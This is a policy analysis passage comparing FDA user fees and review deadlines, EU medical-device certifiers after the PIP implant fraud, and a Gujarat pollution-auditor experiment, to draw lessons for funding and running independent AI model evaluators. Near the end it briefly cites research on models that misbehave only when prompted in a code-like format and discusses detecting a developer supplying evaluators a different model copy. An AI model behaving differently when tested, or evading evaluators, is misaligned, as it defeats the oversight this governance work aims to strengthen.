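| Powerful AI model under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | The developer may release the model |

The 30 days for AI are hard to compare with a two-month drug review because the two jobs are very different. A drug reviewer checks evidence that the company spent years collecting, whereas an AI evaluator often has to produce the evidence by running tests, recruiting experts to attack the model and working out whether a poor score reflects the model or the test. Automated tests may take only hours. A study of whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task can take weeks, and a second study to follow up a surprising result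 may not fit into the month.

With a longer review, newer models may come out before it ends. If developers release models every two months, as David Sacks told the G20, five would come out during a 10-month review. Even a voucher-style review could last until the next release.

The model may also change while evaluators are testing it. Suppose they find a weakness on day 20 of a 30-day window, and the developer retrains the model to fix it by day 27. The evaluators then have three days to test the version that users will get, and most of their results come from the earlier one. The FDA can extend a drug's deadline when a company submits major new data during a review. An AI testing window needs a similar rule, or a late fix could be released almost untested.

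Outsiders can't tell whether the American system for testing AI has a review deadline. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

### A decision or a progress report

The FDA's deadline never forced it to approve a drug, since a rejection also met the goal. Carpenter and colleagues think the deadline still created pressure because missing it is immediately visible and certain to be penalized, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light and may never be traced to a rushed review.

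A government could instead require only a progress report at the deadline. Evaluators would list the tests they had finished, the results, the tests still to do and how long those would take. They would have no reason to hide unfinished work or rush the final interpretation. The danger is that reviews would drift on, as they did in 1991, because nobody would have to end them. There are also options in between. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, on how Congress speeds up federal rule-making, distinguishes between nonbinding time frames, hard deadlines and deadlines with penalties.

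The right choice depends on what happens to the model in the meantime. For a routine update to a model with no dangerous abilities, a progress report after 30 days is enough, and the developer can release the update while testing continues. The FDA already accepts this for moderate-risk changes to drugs. For a model such as OpenAI's Astra, which could do serious damage if its safeguards failed, an unfinished test should delay the release. To keep that delay from becoming indefinite, evaluators could get one fixed-length extension, only if they name the result they are investigating, and would have to decide when it ends.

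Under either arrangement, evaluators need to be able to report that their work is unfinished without losing money. The 1992 law tied the FDA's staff budget to finishing reviews on time, but gave the agency no comparable financial incentive to make the right decisions.

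## FDA user fees and the evidence of industry influence

The fees that came with the review deadlines now pay for most of the FDA's work on drugs. Companies paid $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees in fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Critics argue that an agency so dependent on an industry's money will come to serve that industry. A drug company owes the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee can't buy approval. But drug companies negotiate with the FDA every five years over what the money should achieve, and the best evidence of their influence comes from those negotiations.

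### A fee owed whatever the verdict

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, a company pays an application fee when it submits a new drug and an annual fee for each approved product. Congress sets the total through a formula that adjusts for inflation and workload. The FDA sets the fees so that 20% of the money comes from applications and 80% comes from approved products. Small companies pay nothing for their first application.

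If the FDA reviews a drug and rejects it, the company can resubmit it without paying again. The FDA describes its user fees as "not a fee for service", because the money goes into a pool that the agency spends on drug reviews in general. The agency also picks the reviewers. A medical device maker in Europe, by contrast, chooses and pays the organisation that certifies its product.

The annual fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve more drugs. Companies pay them only for approved products, but the formula largely fixes the total. If the total is $1.2 billion and there are 3,000 products, the fee is $400,000 each. Approving one more product would lower the next annual fee by about $130 per product and leave the agency's income unchanged.

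Companies now usually pay no extra fee to change an approved drug. Congress abolished the fee for supplements, the applications to make such changes, in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). A company therefore saves no fee by deciding that a change is too small to need a supplement. AI evaluators could lose this advantage if they charged for each test, because developers would save money by classing updates as minor.

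The FDA (2024) puts its 2024 budget at about $6.9 billion, less than the $7.2 billion sometimes quoted. Fees supplied 48% of that budget, but the share varies greatly between programmes. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from the FDA, including FDA (2026). The 2026 figures are based on the budget Congress enacted, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

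| Programme | Share from fees, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 69% | 70% | 73% |
| Biological products | 53% | 56% | 57% |
| Medical devices | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| Tobacco | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human food | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Whole agency | 48% | 49% | 52% |

### The floor under public funding

Congress wanted fees to add to taxpayers' money, not replace it. The FDA can therefore collect and spend drug fees only if three conditions hold each year:

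- Congress gives the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it gave $3.52 billion, and the minimum was $1.59 billion.
- Congress specifies the amount of the fees in its annual spending laws.
- The FDA spends at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it spent $399 million, and the minimum was $288 million.

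If Congress misses the first minimum, the FDA has to refund the year's fees. This strongly deters deep cuts in public funding, but it doesn't make Congress raise that funding as fast as the companies' fees grow. Fees covered 7% of the cost of the drug review programme in 1993, 75% in 2023 and about 77% in 2025. If the FDA had spent only the legal minimum of public money in 2025, the share would have been about 83%.

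The device and generic drug programmes have similar rules but less room to spare. *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme jeopardy* (Gaffney, 2025) puts their public spending in 2024 at only 16% and 17% above the minimum. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026 Funding* reported that, under one budget proposal, the FDA might have to cut programmes without fees to keep its spending on reviews high enough to meet the rule.

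### Does dependence on fees change decisions?

The FDA's reliance on fees is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the agency approves drugs it should reject. Comparing decisions before and after 1992 can't establish whether fees have that effect, because Congress introduced the fees, the review deadlines and the money for extra reviewers together, which makes any effect of the fees alone very hard to isolate.

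Dependence on user fees does give the companies leverage when the law comes up for renewal. Without a new law every five years, the FDA would lose most of its money for drug reviews, so it badly needs an agreement that the industry will support in Congress.

Tobacco companies fund the FDA's entire tobacco programme, but their fees do not have to be renewed. The companies can still lobby, but they have no scheduled occasion to trade their support for concessions. So the percentage of a regulator's budget that comes from industry is a poor guide to industry's power over it, and whether the fees must be renewed periodically matters more.

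### Goals negotiated with industry

Before each renewal, the FDA and trade associations agree on a "commitment letter", which lists what the agency will do in return for the fees. Congress has generally accepted these terms unchanged. The deadlines that Carpenter studied came from the first of these agreements, and the FDA hired nearly 600 reviewers to meet its goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. If Carpenter is right that deadlines made some decisions worse, they are the clearest known way that fees could harm patients, even if no reviewer is biased.

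The user-fee talks for 2028 to 2032 show how much more access companies get than anyone else. Between early November 2025 and early January 2026, the FDA listed 57 meetings with industry and three with patient groups and other outsiders. Those numbers exaggerate the gap somewhat, because many of the industry meetings covered a single topic and several often took place on the same day, but only the companies were negotiating. At the last session, on 15 May 2026, eight FDA officials met 14 industry representatives, including people from Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen, according to FDA minutes (2026).

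The FDA and industry discuss wording line by line. In one meeting, the FDA accepted industry's proposed revision, and industry suggested changes to the goals of an outside assessment. Companies also help decide how the FDA will monitor drugs for harm once they are on sale. In January 2026, representatives of Johnson & Johnson and Amgen took part in talks on safety monitoring, according to minutes from the FDA (2026).

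Patient and consumer groups had far less say. At a two-hour meeting in April, they heard an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about public health outcomes and researchers' access to data (minutes in FDA, 2026). A month later they asked whether the FDA would publish the changes it wanted in the law along with the letter. The agency said it would consider the request.

The negotiations can also affect what counts as evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center essay *Worst of Both Worlds*, by the law student Danny Finley, reports that in 2012 manufacturers negotiated for reviews to include data from outside conventional clinical trials. Critics worried that the data would be easier to manipulate. But such data can be useful, for example when a disease is too rare for a large trial, so the change doesn't prove that standards fell.

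Industry also doesn't always win. In the latest talks, companies wanted the FDA to simplify its review of proposals for early human trials, but the FDA refused to negotiate that as part of the fee agreement, according to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). The record is good evidence that companies help set the FDA's agenda, but much weaker evidence that this harms patients.

### Jobs after government

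A reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company might avoid antagonizing it. In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 worked or consulted for the industry. Senior officials also move to industry. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, left in January 2025 and became Pfizer's chief medical officer the following month.

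These moves show that there is an opportunity for industry influence, but they don't show that it changes reviewers' decisions. A cancer specialist who knows how drug trials work has few other obvious employers, and companies may value someone with a reputation for finding problems. Bien and Prasad did not test whether reviewers who later joined the industry had treated similar drugs more leniently than those who did not, which would be better evidence.

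The FDA typically takes departing staff off reviews that could conflict with their next job, according to Gaffney. This helps once someone has decided to leave, but it leaves fewer people to do the reviews and doesn't apply to a reviewer who hopes for an offer in a few years. Abolishing user fees would not remove this conflict of interest, since a reviewer paid by taxpayers can hope for the same job.

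### Aduhelm and close contact during a review

Aduhelm is the best-known recent case in which critics accused the FDA of getting too close to a company. Biogen developed the drug to slow Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more data, it concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit.

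The FDA's outside advisers recommended against approving Aduhelm in November 2020. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, through the accelerated route, on the grounds that the drug removed amyloid and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year. It sold very badly, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated the approval process and reported in December 2022 that it was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the agency had not properly recorded all of them. FDA staff and Biogen also worked together on a joint briefing document about the evidence for the outside advisers, although it included a dissent from the FDA's statistician.

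The FDA replied that frequent contact with companies is part of its job. Such contact can help a reviewer understand complicated data, and Biogen's were unusually complicated. Patient groups were also pressing for a treatment, and some FDA officials sincerely believed the results of the successful trial. A related drug, Leqembi, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, so the theory behind Aduhelm was not baseless. But that result came after Aduhelm's approval, so it can't justify the decision.

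The Aduhelm case is weak evidence about the influence of the fee itself, which Biogen would have owed even if the FDA had rejected the drug. It is better evidence that a reviewer can become a collaborator. The same could easily happen to AI evaluators, because they depend on developers to explain a model, provide access and fix technical faults. Evaluators could at least log every substantive contact and write their findings without the developer's help. The House committees recommended that the FDA keep better records and adopt rules for any joint briefing documents.

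In other cases, the pressure came from senior officials. Finley describes how FDA reviewers found no satisfactory evidence that Elevidys, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, worked for all the patients it was meant for, but a senior official approved it anyway. The FDA later restricted its use and added a warning after two teenagers died of liver failure. Observers blamed industry influence, but the case would look much the same if the official had given more weight to desperate families.

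### Abolish the fees, open the talks or leave them alone

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has repeatedly opposed user fees, arguing that they let industry capture the FDA, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Stakeholder Consultation on Prescription Drug User Fee Reauthorization*. Marty Makary wanted lower fees when he ran the agency. Congress could abolish the fees. But without them, the FDA would have needed about $1.76 billion of public money in 2025, instead of $399 million, to pay for the same drug reviews. The administration has shown no sign of wanting to pay that. For 2027, it asked Congress to cut the FDA's public funding by 3% and increase its fees by 6%.

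Therese Ziaks and colleagues at Yale would keep the fees but change the negotiations. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* article in August 2025, they proposed that the FDA include public representatives in its talks with industry, instead of meeting them separately, and publish replies to comments on the draft letter. They found that the FDA held only six meetings with public stakeholders during the previous negotiations, which lasted more than a year (Hayes, 2025, *Yale experts urge reforming – not gutting – PDUFA*). The law calls for monthly meetings. The Yale group concedes that openness could slow the talks, but points out that private talks have also run late.

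Business groups defend the present system as necessary to fund enough reviewers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits the fees with faster reviews and reports current median approval times of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. It adds that 70% of new medicines used to be approved abroad first, whereas about 70% now reach the United States first. These gains are large, but they mostly support having more reviewers, whom taxpayers could have paid for if Congress had been willing.

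The Yale proposal has the best support. It addresses the kind of influence the evidence shows most clearly, and it doesn't depend on Congress providing more than a billion dollars a year. But patient groups may lack the staff to follow dozens of technical meetings, and some take money from drug companies.

### Public money has its own politics

In April 2025 the government began laying off FDA staff. It eliminated about 3,500 positions, nearly 20% of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). The layoffs spared reviewers but removed many of their support staff. Former officials told Gaffney that about half of the FDA's fee negotiators had left through layoffs and other departures. A separate rule allowed the agency to hire only one person for every four who left.

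The fees did not protect the FDA from this, because the government still controls its staff and Congress still decides each year how much fee money it may spend. Some of that money paid for the layoffs. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII industry questions increased spending* reports that when industry negotiators asked why the payroll for drug reviews had risen, the FDA cited severance and unused leave among the reasons. Finley concludes that the FDA is exposed to both industry and politicians.

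A regulator funded entirely by taxpayers would have had even less protection from cuts in 2025, because the refund rule gave the government a reason not to cut the FDA too far. FDA staff feared that the layoffs would trigger refunds, but the agency met all three conditions for its drug programme that year.

### The renewal for 2028 to 2032

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA released its proposed agreement with industry in August 2026, and the public had until 16 October to comment. The government must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. A separate agreement on device fees faces the same deadlines, according to MedTech Dive.

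The drug proposal would not change the main review deadlines. Eglovitch reported that it would set aside money to restaff the programme to roughly its 2025 level. It would also let the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, while a company corrects faults that inspectors found at its factory, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The extension would reduce one source of pressure to rush a decision.

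Two of the proposed fee changes show that governments can use fees for purposes other than improving reviews. A company would pay half the application fee if it had run at least one early trial in the United States, and only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. The proposal would also bring back a fee for one kind of supplement, which a company would pay when it first seeks to extend certain rare-disease drugs to a more common condition.

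Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, but an FDA official doesn't expect that to affect the renewal of user fees, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expects a Democratic Congress to defend the FDA's normal procedures more firmly, though the industry still has to help pass the law. The FDA can't easily do without the fees, so politicians often treat the renewal as a must-pass bill and attach other demands to it. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) noted that recent renewals had all taken unexpected turns.

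### A handful of payers

Hundreds of drug makers share the FDA's fees, so no single company's payment matters much. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $150 million, funded by equal fees from each company. If one of 300 companies stops paying, the evaluator loses $500,000. If one of three stops paying, it loses $50 million and may have to lay off a third of its staff.

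A financial reserve would help an AI evaluator withstand a loss of income. The drug law sets a target of enough to cover 10 to 14 weeks of work. An evaluator that lost a third of its income could operate for 30 weeks on a 10-week reserve, and would need a reserve of about 17 weeks to last a year. The FDA can also refuse to accept an application from a company that owes fees. An AI evaluator would need a similar power to block a release. Otherwise, a developer could threaten to stop paying whenever it disliked a report.

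Pooling the money also protects reviewers less when so few companies contribute. An FDA reviewer has little reason to think about how much of the budget comes from the company that made a particular drug. If three AI companies paid equally, every evaluator would know that a third of the budget came from the developer whose model they were testing. Evaluators would also have fewer future employers to choose from, so offending one could rule out a large share of their job options.

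Three companies could agree on a negotiating position much more easily than hundreds with different interests, such as small firms that want waivers and large firms that want faster reviews. But AI developers are also fierce rivals, and each might want the evaluator to be strict with the other two. That could help if the same rules applied to all three. Negotiating with each company separately would be dangerous, because each could ask the evaluator for a private concession in return for paying its third of the budget.

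Tobacco fees may be a better model for AI than drug fees, because a few large companies dominate both the tobacco and AI industries, and the FDA doesn't have to renegotiate tobacco fees. Permanent fees for AI developers would avoid a negotiation every five years, but Congress would also lose a regular chance to fix a bad formula. Because AI changes so quickly, Congress would need another way to update the total, such as adjusting it each year for the number of models and updates that evaluators had to test.

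## Certifiers chosen and paid by the company they inspect

Drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews but can't choose their reviewers. In the European Union, medical device makers choose and pay the private certifiers, called notified bodies, that inspect them. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, approved a French company's breast implants for years while the company filled some of them with cheap industrial silicone. The scandal made this arrangement look dangerous, but the best test of such arrangements is a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India. When researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work, false reports fell by about 80%.

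### How notified bodies work

The EU designed the system in the 1980s to help goods move freely between member countries. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, explain that EU law sets the essential requirements for a type of product, and European standards organisations write the technical details. A manufacturer that meets the requirements puts a CE mark on its product and can sell it in every member country.

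Makers of low-risk products can apply the CE mark without outside approval. For a riskier medical device, the maker first needs a certificate from a notified body, so called because a national government authorises it and notifies the European Commission. Most notified bodies are private companies.

Under the rules that applied to breast implants until 2021, a notified body inspected the manufacturer's quality system, examined the design documents, and returned periodically to check that the company was still following the approved system. Most of this work concerned procedures and paperwork rather than finished products.

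A manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU that is authorised for its type of device, and can compare them on price, speed and how strict they seem. A certifier with a reputation for strictness may lose business to a more lenient one. Because a certificate is valid throughout the EU, a government that authorises a lax certifier also puts patients in other countries at risk.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed

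Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), founded in France in 1991, sold breast implants around the world. Around 2000, its managers began to save money by filling some of them with industrial silicone gel instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it every time. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, TÜV Rheinland announced all eight visits in advance, never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records.

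TÜV Rheinland defends this record in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), arguing that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP deceived its auditors with extensive false documentation. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

Even so, fairly simple checks would probably have exposed the fraud. If a tenth of PIP's implants contained industrial gel, a random sample of 29 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If half did, five would have been enough. The inspectors would have had to pick the implants themselves, without warning, and send them to a laboratory that could tell industrial gel from medical gel.

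TÜV's inspectors might not have needed a laboratory to detect the fraud. In 2021 a French appeals court, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, found that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and that the mismatch was obvious and lasted for several years (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Another appeals court found that PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004. Before these rulings, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen described falsified invoices that made the purchases look normal. The court findings are more specific, and they suggest that the cover-up was less thorough than TÜV claims.

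The fraud came to light through patients and doctors. A surgeon reported problems, and PIP could not explain a rise in reports of faulty implants. The French medicines agency then inspected the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010 (ANSM, *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP*, 2013) and banned the implants on 30 March. ANSM (2013) estimated that about 30,000 women in France had them by then. Worldwide, hundreds of thousands of women had received them.

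PIP's implants ruptured and leaked more often than other implants, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed. PIP had used the industrial gel at random, so a woman could only find out which gel she had by having surgery.

PIP's payments to its certifier do not fully explain why the fraud lasted so long. Government inspectors, whom PIP did not pay, also visited the company in 2001, around the time the fraud began, as Afssaps' *Situation update on checking procedures* (2012) records. But there is some evidence that TÜV and PIP had become too close. TÜV's French subsidiary did most of the audits and had done business with PIP since 1997. French judges found that the two companies had grown steadily closer, that the subsidiary handled the commercial relationship, including TÜV's fee, and that its auditors had played down problems at the factory.

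### A duty to act on warning signs

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. Her case reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. The court also said that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law decides whether they can claim damages (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017).

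Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim four months later. It saw no proof that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before she received her implants in 2008.

French courts mostly ruled against TÜV, after several reversals. In 2021 the court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each an advance of €3,000 for anxiety, a total of about €40 million. It rejected claims from another 6,205 who had not proved that they had the model TÜV certified. In a smaller case, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

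In May 2023 France's highest court upheld a finding that TÜV should have made a surprise visit to PIP by September 2006. TÜV's auditors had repeatedly found serious problems with PIP's sterilisation and complaint handling. The lower court was sure that a surprise visit would have uncovered the industrial gel, because PIP would have had no time to hide the drums. The judges also thought that TÜV's duty might have begun before 2006, since the missing gel purchases were already visible in the accounts. TÜV had argued that PIP's implants did not rupture unusually often until late 2009.

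The litigation continued after the ruling. The court overturned all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon. In 2024 it again held that the certifier could be liable, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025). The threat of damages gives a certifier a reason to be strict with a paying client, but that threat is weaker when courts are still deciding liability more than a decade after the harm.

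The EU court's rule requires a certifier to investigate when it sees warning signs, but a certifier that never checks the company's accounts or examines a product will see fewer of them. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that announced visits are very unlikely to uncover a fraud like PIP's, and that certification depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules.

AI evaluators could make the same mistake if they test only the copy of a model that the developer gives them. They could check that customers get the same model by buying ordinary access under another name, at times the developer can't predict, and comparing its answers with those of the copy they were given. This would cost very little, unlike a surprise factory visit.

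### Stricter rules and longer queues

The EU replaced its device rules in 2017 with a regulation that took effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of its products. PIP's fraud lasted about eight years, so under these rules the company would have faced at least one such visit. A lead auditor generally can't inspect the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

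Authorisation also became stricter. Existing notified bodies had to apply again, and experts from the Commission and other member countries now help the national authority assess applicants. To limit shopping around for a lenient certifier, the regulation bars manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals. Manufacturers can still start with a certifier known to be lenient, and they still pay the certifier they choose.

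Patients and doctors may also struggle to find out what a certifier knows. Prescrire, a French medical journal, reported that a different notified body had refused to release data, citing its contract and its duty of secrecy towards its client. A public agency can also withhold information, but not because of a duty to a paying client.

The stricter authorisation left too few certifiers for the work. The EU has extended the transition to the new rules several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. Under an extension agreed in 2023, many older devices can stay on sale with their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, even though weak certificates were part of the reason for the reform.

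An official evaluation found that the rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients, as Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in a briefing for the European Parliament. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a simpler version. It would set time limits for certification, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The FDA's experience suggests that certifiers would then need protection from pressure to rush.

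Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the proposal would also let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on future changes in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans do. A public agency decides whether the tests in such a plan are good enough in the United States, while in the EU a company hired by the manufacturer would decide. A lenient certifier could then do more damage, because approving one weak plan could let through many updates.

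Separate draft rules would make notified bodies more open about their timelines, quotations and costs, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*. That should help manufacturers compare prices, but it would not reward certifiers for finding faults.

### The FDA's outside reviewers

The United States has tried a much more limited version. Since 1997 the FDA has accredited private organisations to review applications for some moderate-risk devices. The scheme is voluntary, according to the FDA's *510(k) Third-Party Review Program*. A company that uses it picks an accredited reviewer and pays that reviewer's price instead of the FDA's fee. The reviewer sends the application to the FDA with a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision.

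Few device companies use outside reviewers. 510k Database's *Third-Party Review* counts 68 applications through outside reviewers in 2022, 68 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 60 in 2025, or about 2% of the roughly 3,000 devices the FDA clears each year by the 510(k) route. One likely reason is that FDA staff often repeated the outside reviewer's work, which removed much of the benefit of paying for it. In 2017 the agency agreed to work towards ending routine repeat reviews, but use of outside reviewers has stayed low.

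The FDA publishes figures on each reviewer that completes at least five applications, including how often the agency put those applications on hold and how long they took. These figures help a manufacturer choose an efficient reviewer, but they don't show whether devices cleared through these reviewers harmed more patients than other devices did. One reviewer, Accelerated Device Approval Services, no longer had the FDA's recognition by August 2021.

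The FDA can overrule a lenient reviewer and has its own staff review the riskiest devices, which reduces the danger of letting companies choose their reviewers. In the EU, by contrast, a notified body's certificate is usually the final decision, even for many high-risk devices.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody knows what TÜV would have found if someone else had chosen and paid it, so one scandal can't show how much the payment arrangement matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this directly in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

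Since 1996 highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, an auditor could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

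The researchers worked with the board and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
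3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both arrangements. The first three rows of the table cover all the main pollutants and come from the paper's regression estimates. The last two cover particulates (soot and dust).

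| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

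Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but the repeat checks found that only 41% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new system, where they had less to gain from lying, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. By the second year, 15 of the 34 firms were working under both the old and new systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new rules than under the old ones.

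About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

This result is less secure than the one on honesty because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts without necessarily reaching the limit.

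The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. Even if the true benefits were several times smaller, they would roughly have covered the cost.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat checks separately. They introduced them together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

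The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution levels reported by auditors in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, while those reported under the old system stayed flat. This suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The higher fee is unlikely to have worked alone. It paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more than the old price, but the researchers estimate that doing the job properly cost an extra 26,000. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

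Each part also closes a loophole left by another. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, a lenient auditor will keep getting work. A plant can also bribe an auditor assigned by someone else if nobody checks the readings. A government that copied only the central fund, probably the easiest part to introduce, would be adopting something the experiment never tested. The EU's limit on how long a lead auditor can inspect one company is also less reassuring, since Gujarat already had a similar limit when its auditors were faking nearly three readings in ten.

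### From smoke to AI models

A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can check it by measuring the same chimney again. AI evaluators often have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether a model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and two honest teams could disagree on the answer. If their pay depended on agreement, they might stick to conventional tests and avoid the unusual ones that are most likely to reveal a new danger.

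Repeat checks could also miss whatever the original evaluation missed. The engineering colleges used the same methods as the auditors, which worked because the methods were sound and the problem was dishonesty. If two AI teams run the same weak test, they will overlook the same ability. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, some models misbehaved only when asked to answer in a code-like format. A second team would have to design some of its own tests to find such a problem.

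Other findings are easier to check. A second team could put a fixed set of harmful requests to a saved copy of the model and count the refusals. They would need a saved copy because a developer could update the model within ten days, the typical gap between an audit and a repeat check in Gujarat. The evaluators would also have to allow for chance, because two honest teams will rarely get exactly the same refusal rate.

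Gujarat's checks were a strong deterrent partly because each auditor did many audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor with 15 plants has a 96% chance of at least one check. An AI evaluator that tests three models a year would have only a 49% chance, so a regulator would do better to repeat part of every evaluation.

Random assignment would also be harder. The experiment could draw on dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. A regulator could assign evaluators to developers for two or three years and then rotate them, provided neither side could end the arrangement early over a bad report.

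Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the board could punish the plants. It threatened to close plants or ordered their power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of violations below one and a half times the limit. This may explain why moderately dirty plants barely improved. A developer that can release its model whatever the evaluators find similarly has little reason to fix a problem.

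## Who pays AI evaluators, and proposals to change it

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, is probably the best-known outside evaluator of AI models. It takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. Even a financially independent evaluator can therefore lose access it needs if it offends a developer.

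### Where the money comes from

METR runs on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED, as well as large American foundations and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice under a small contract. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and from anyone donating at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

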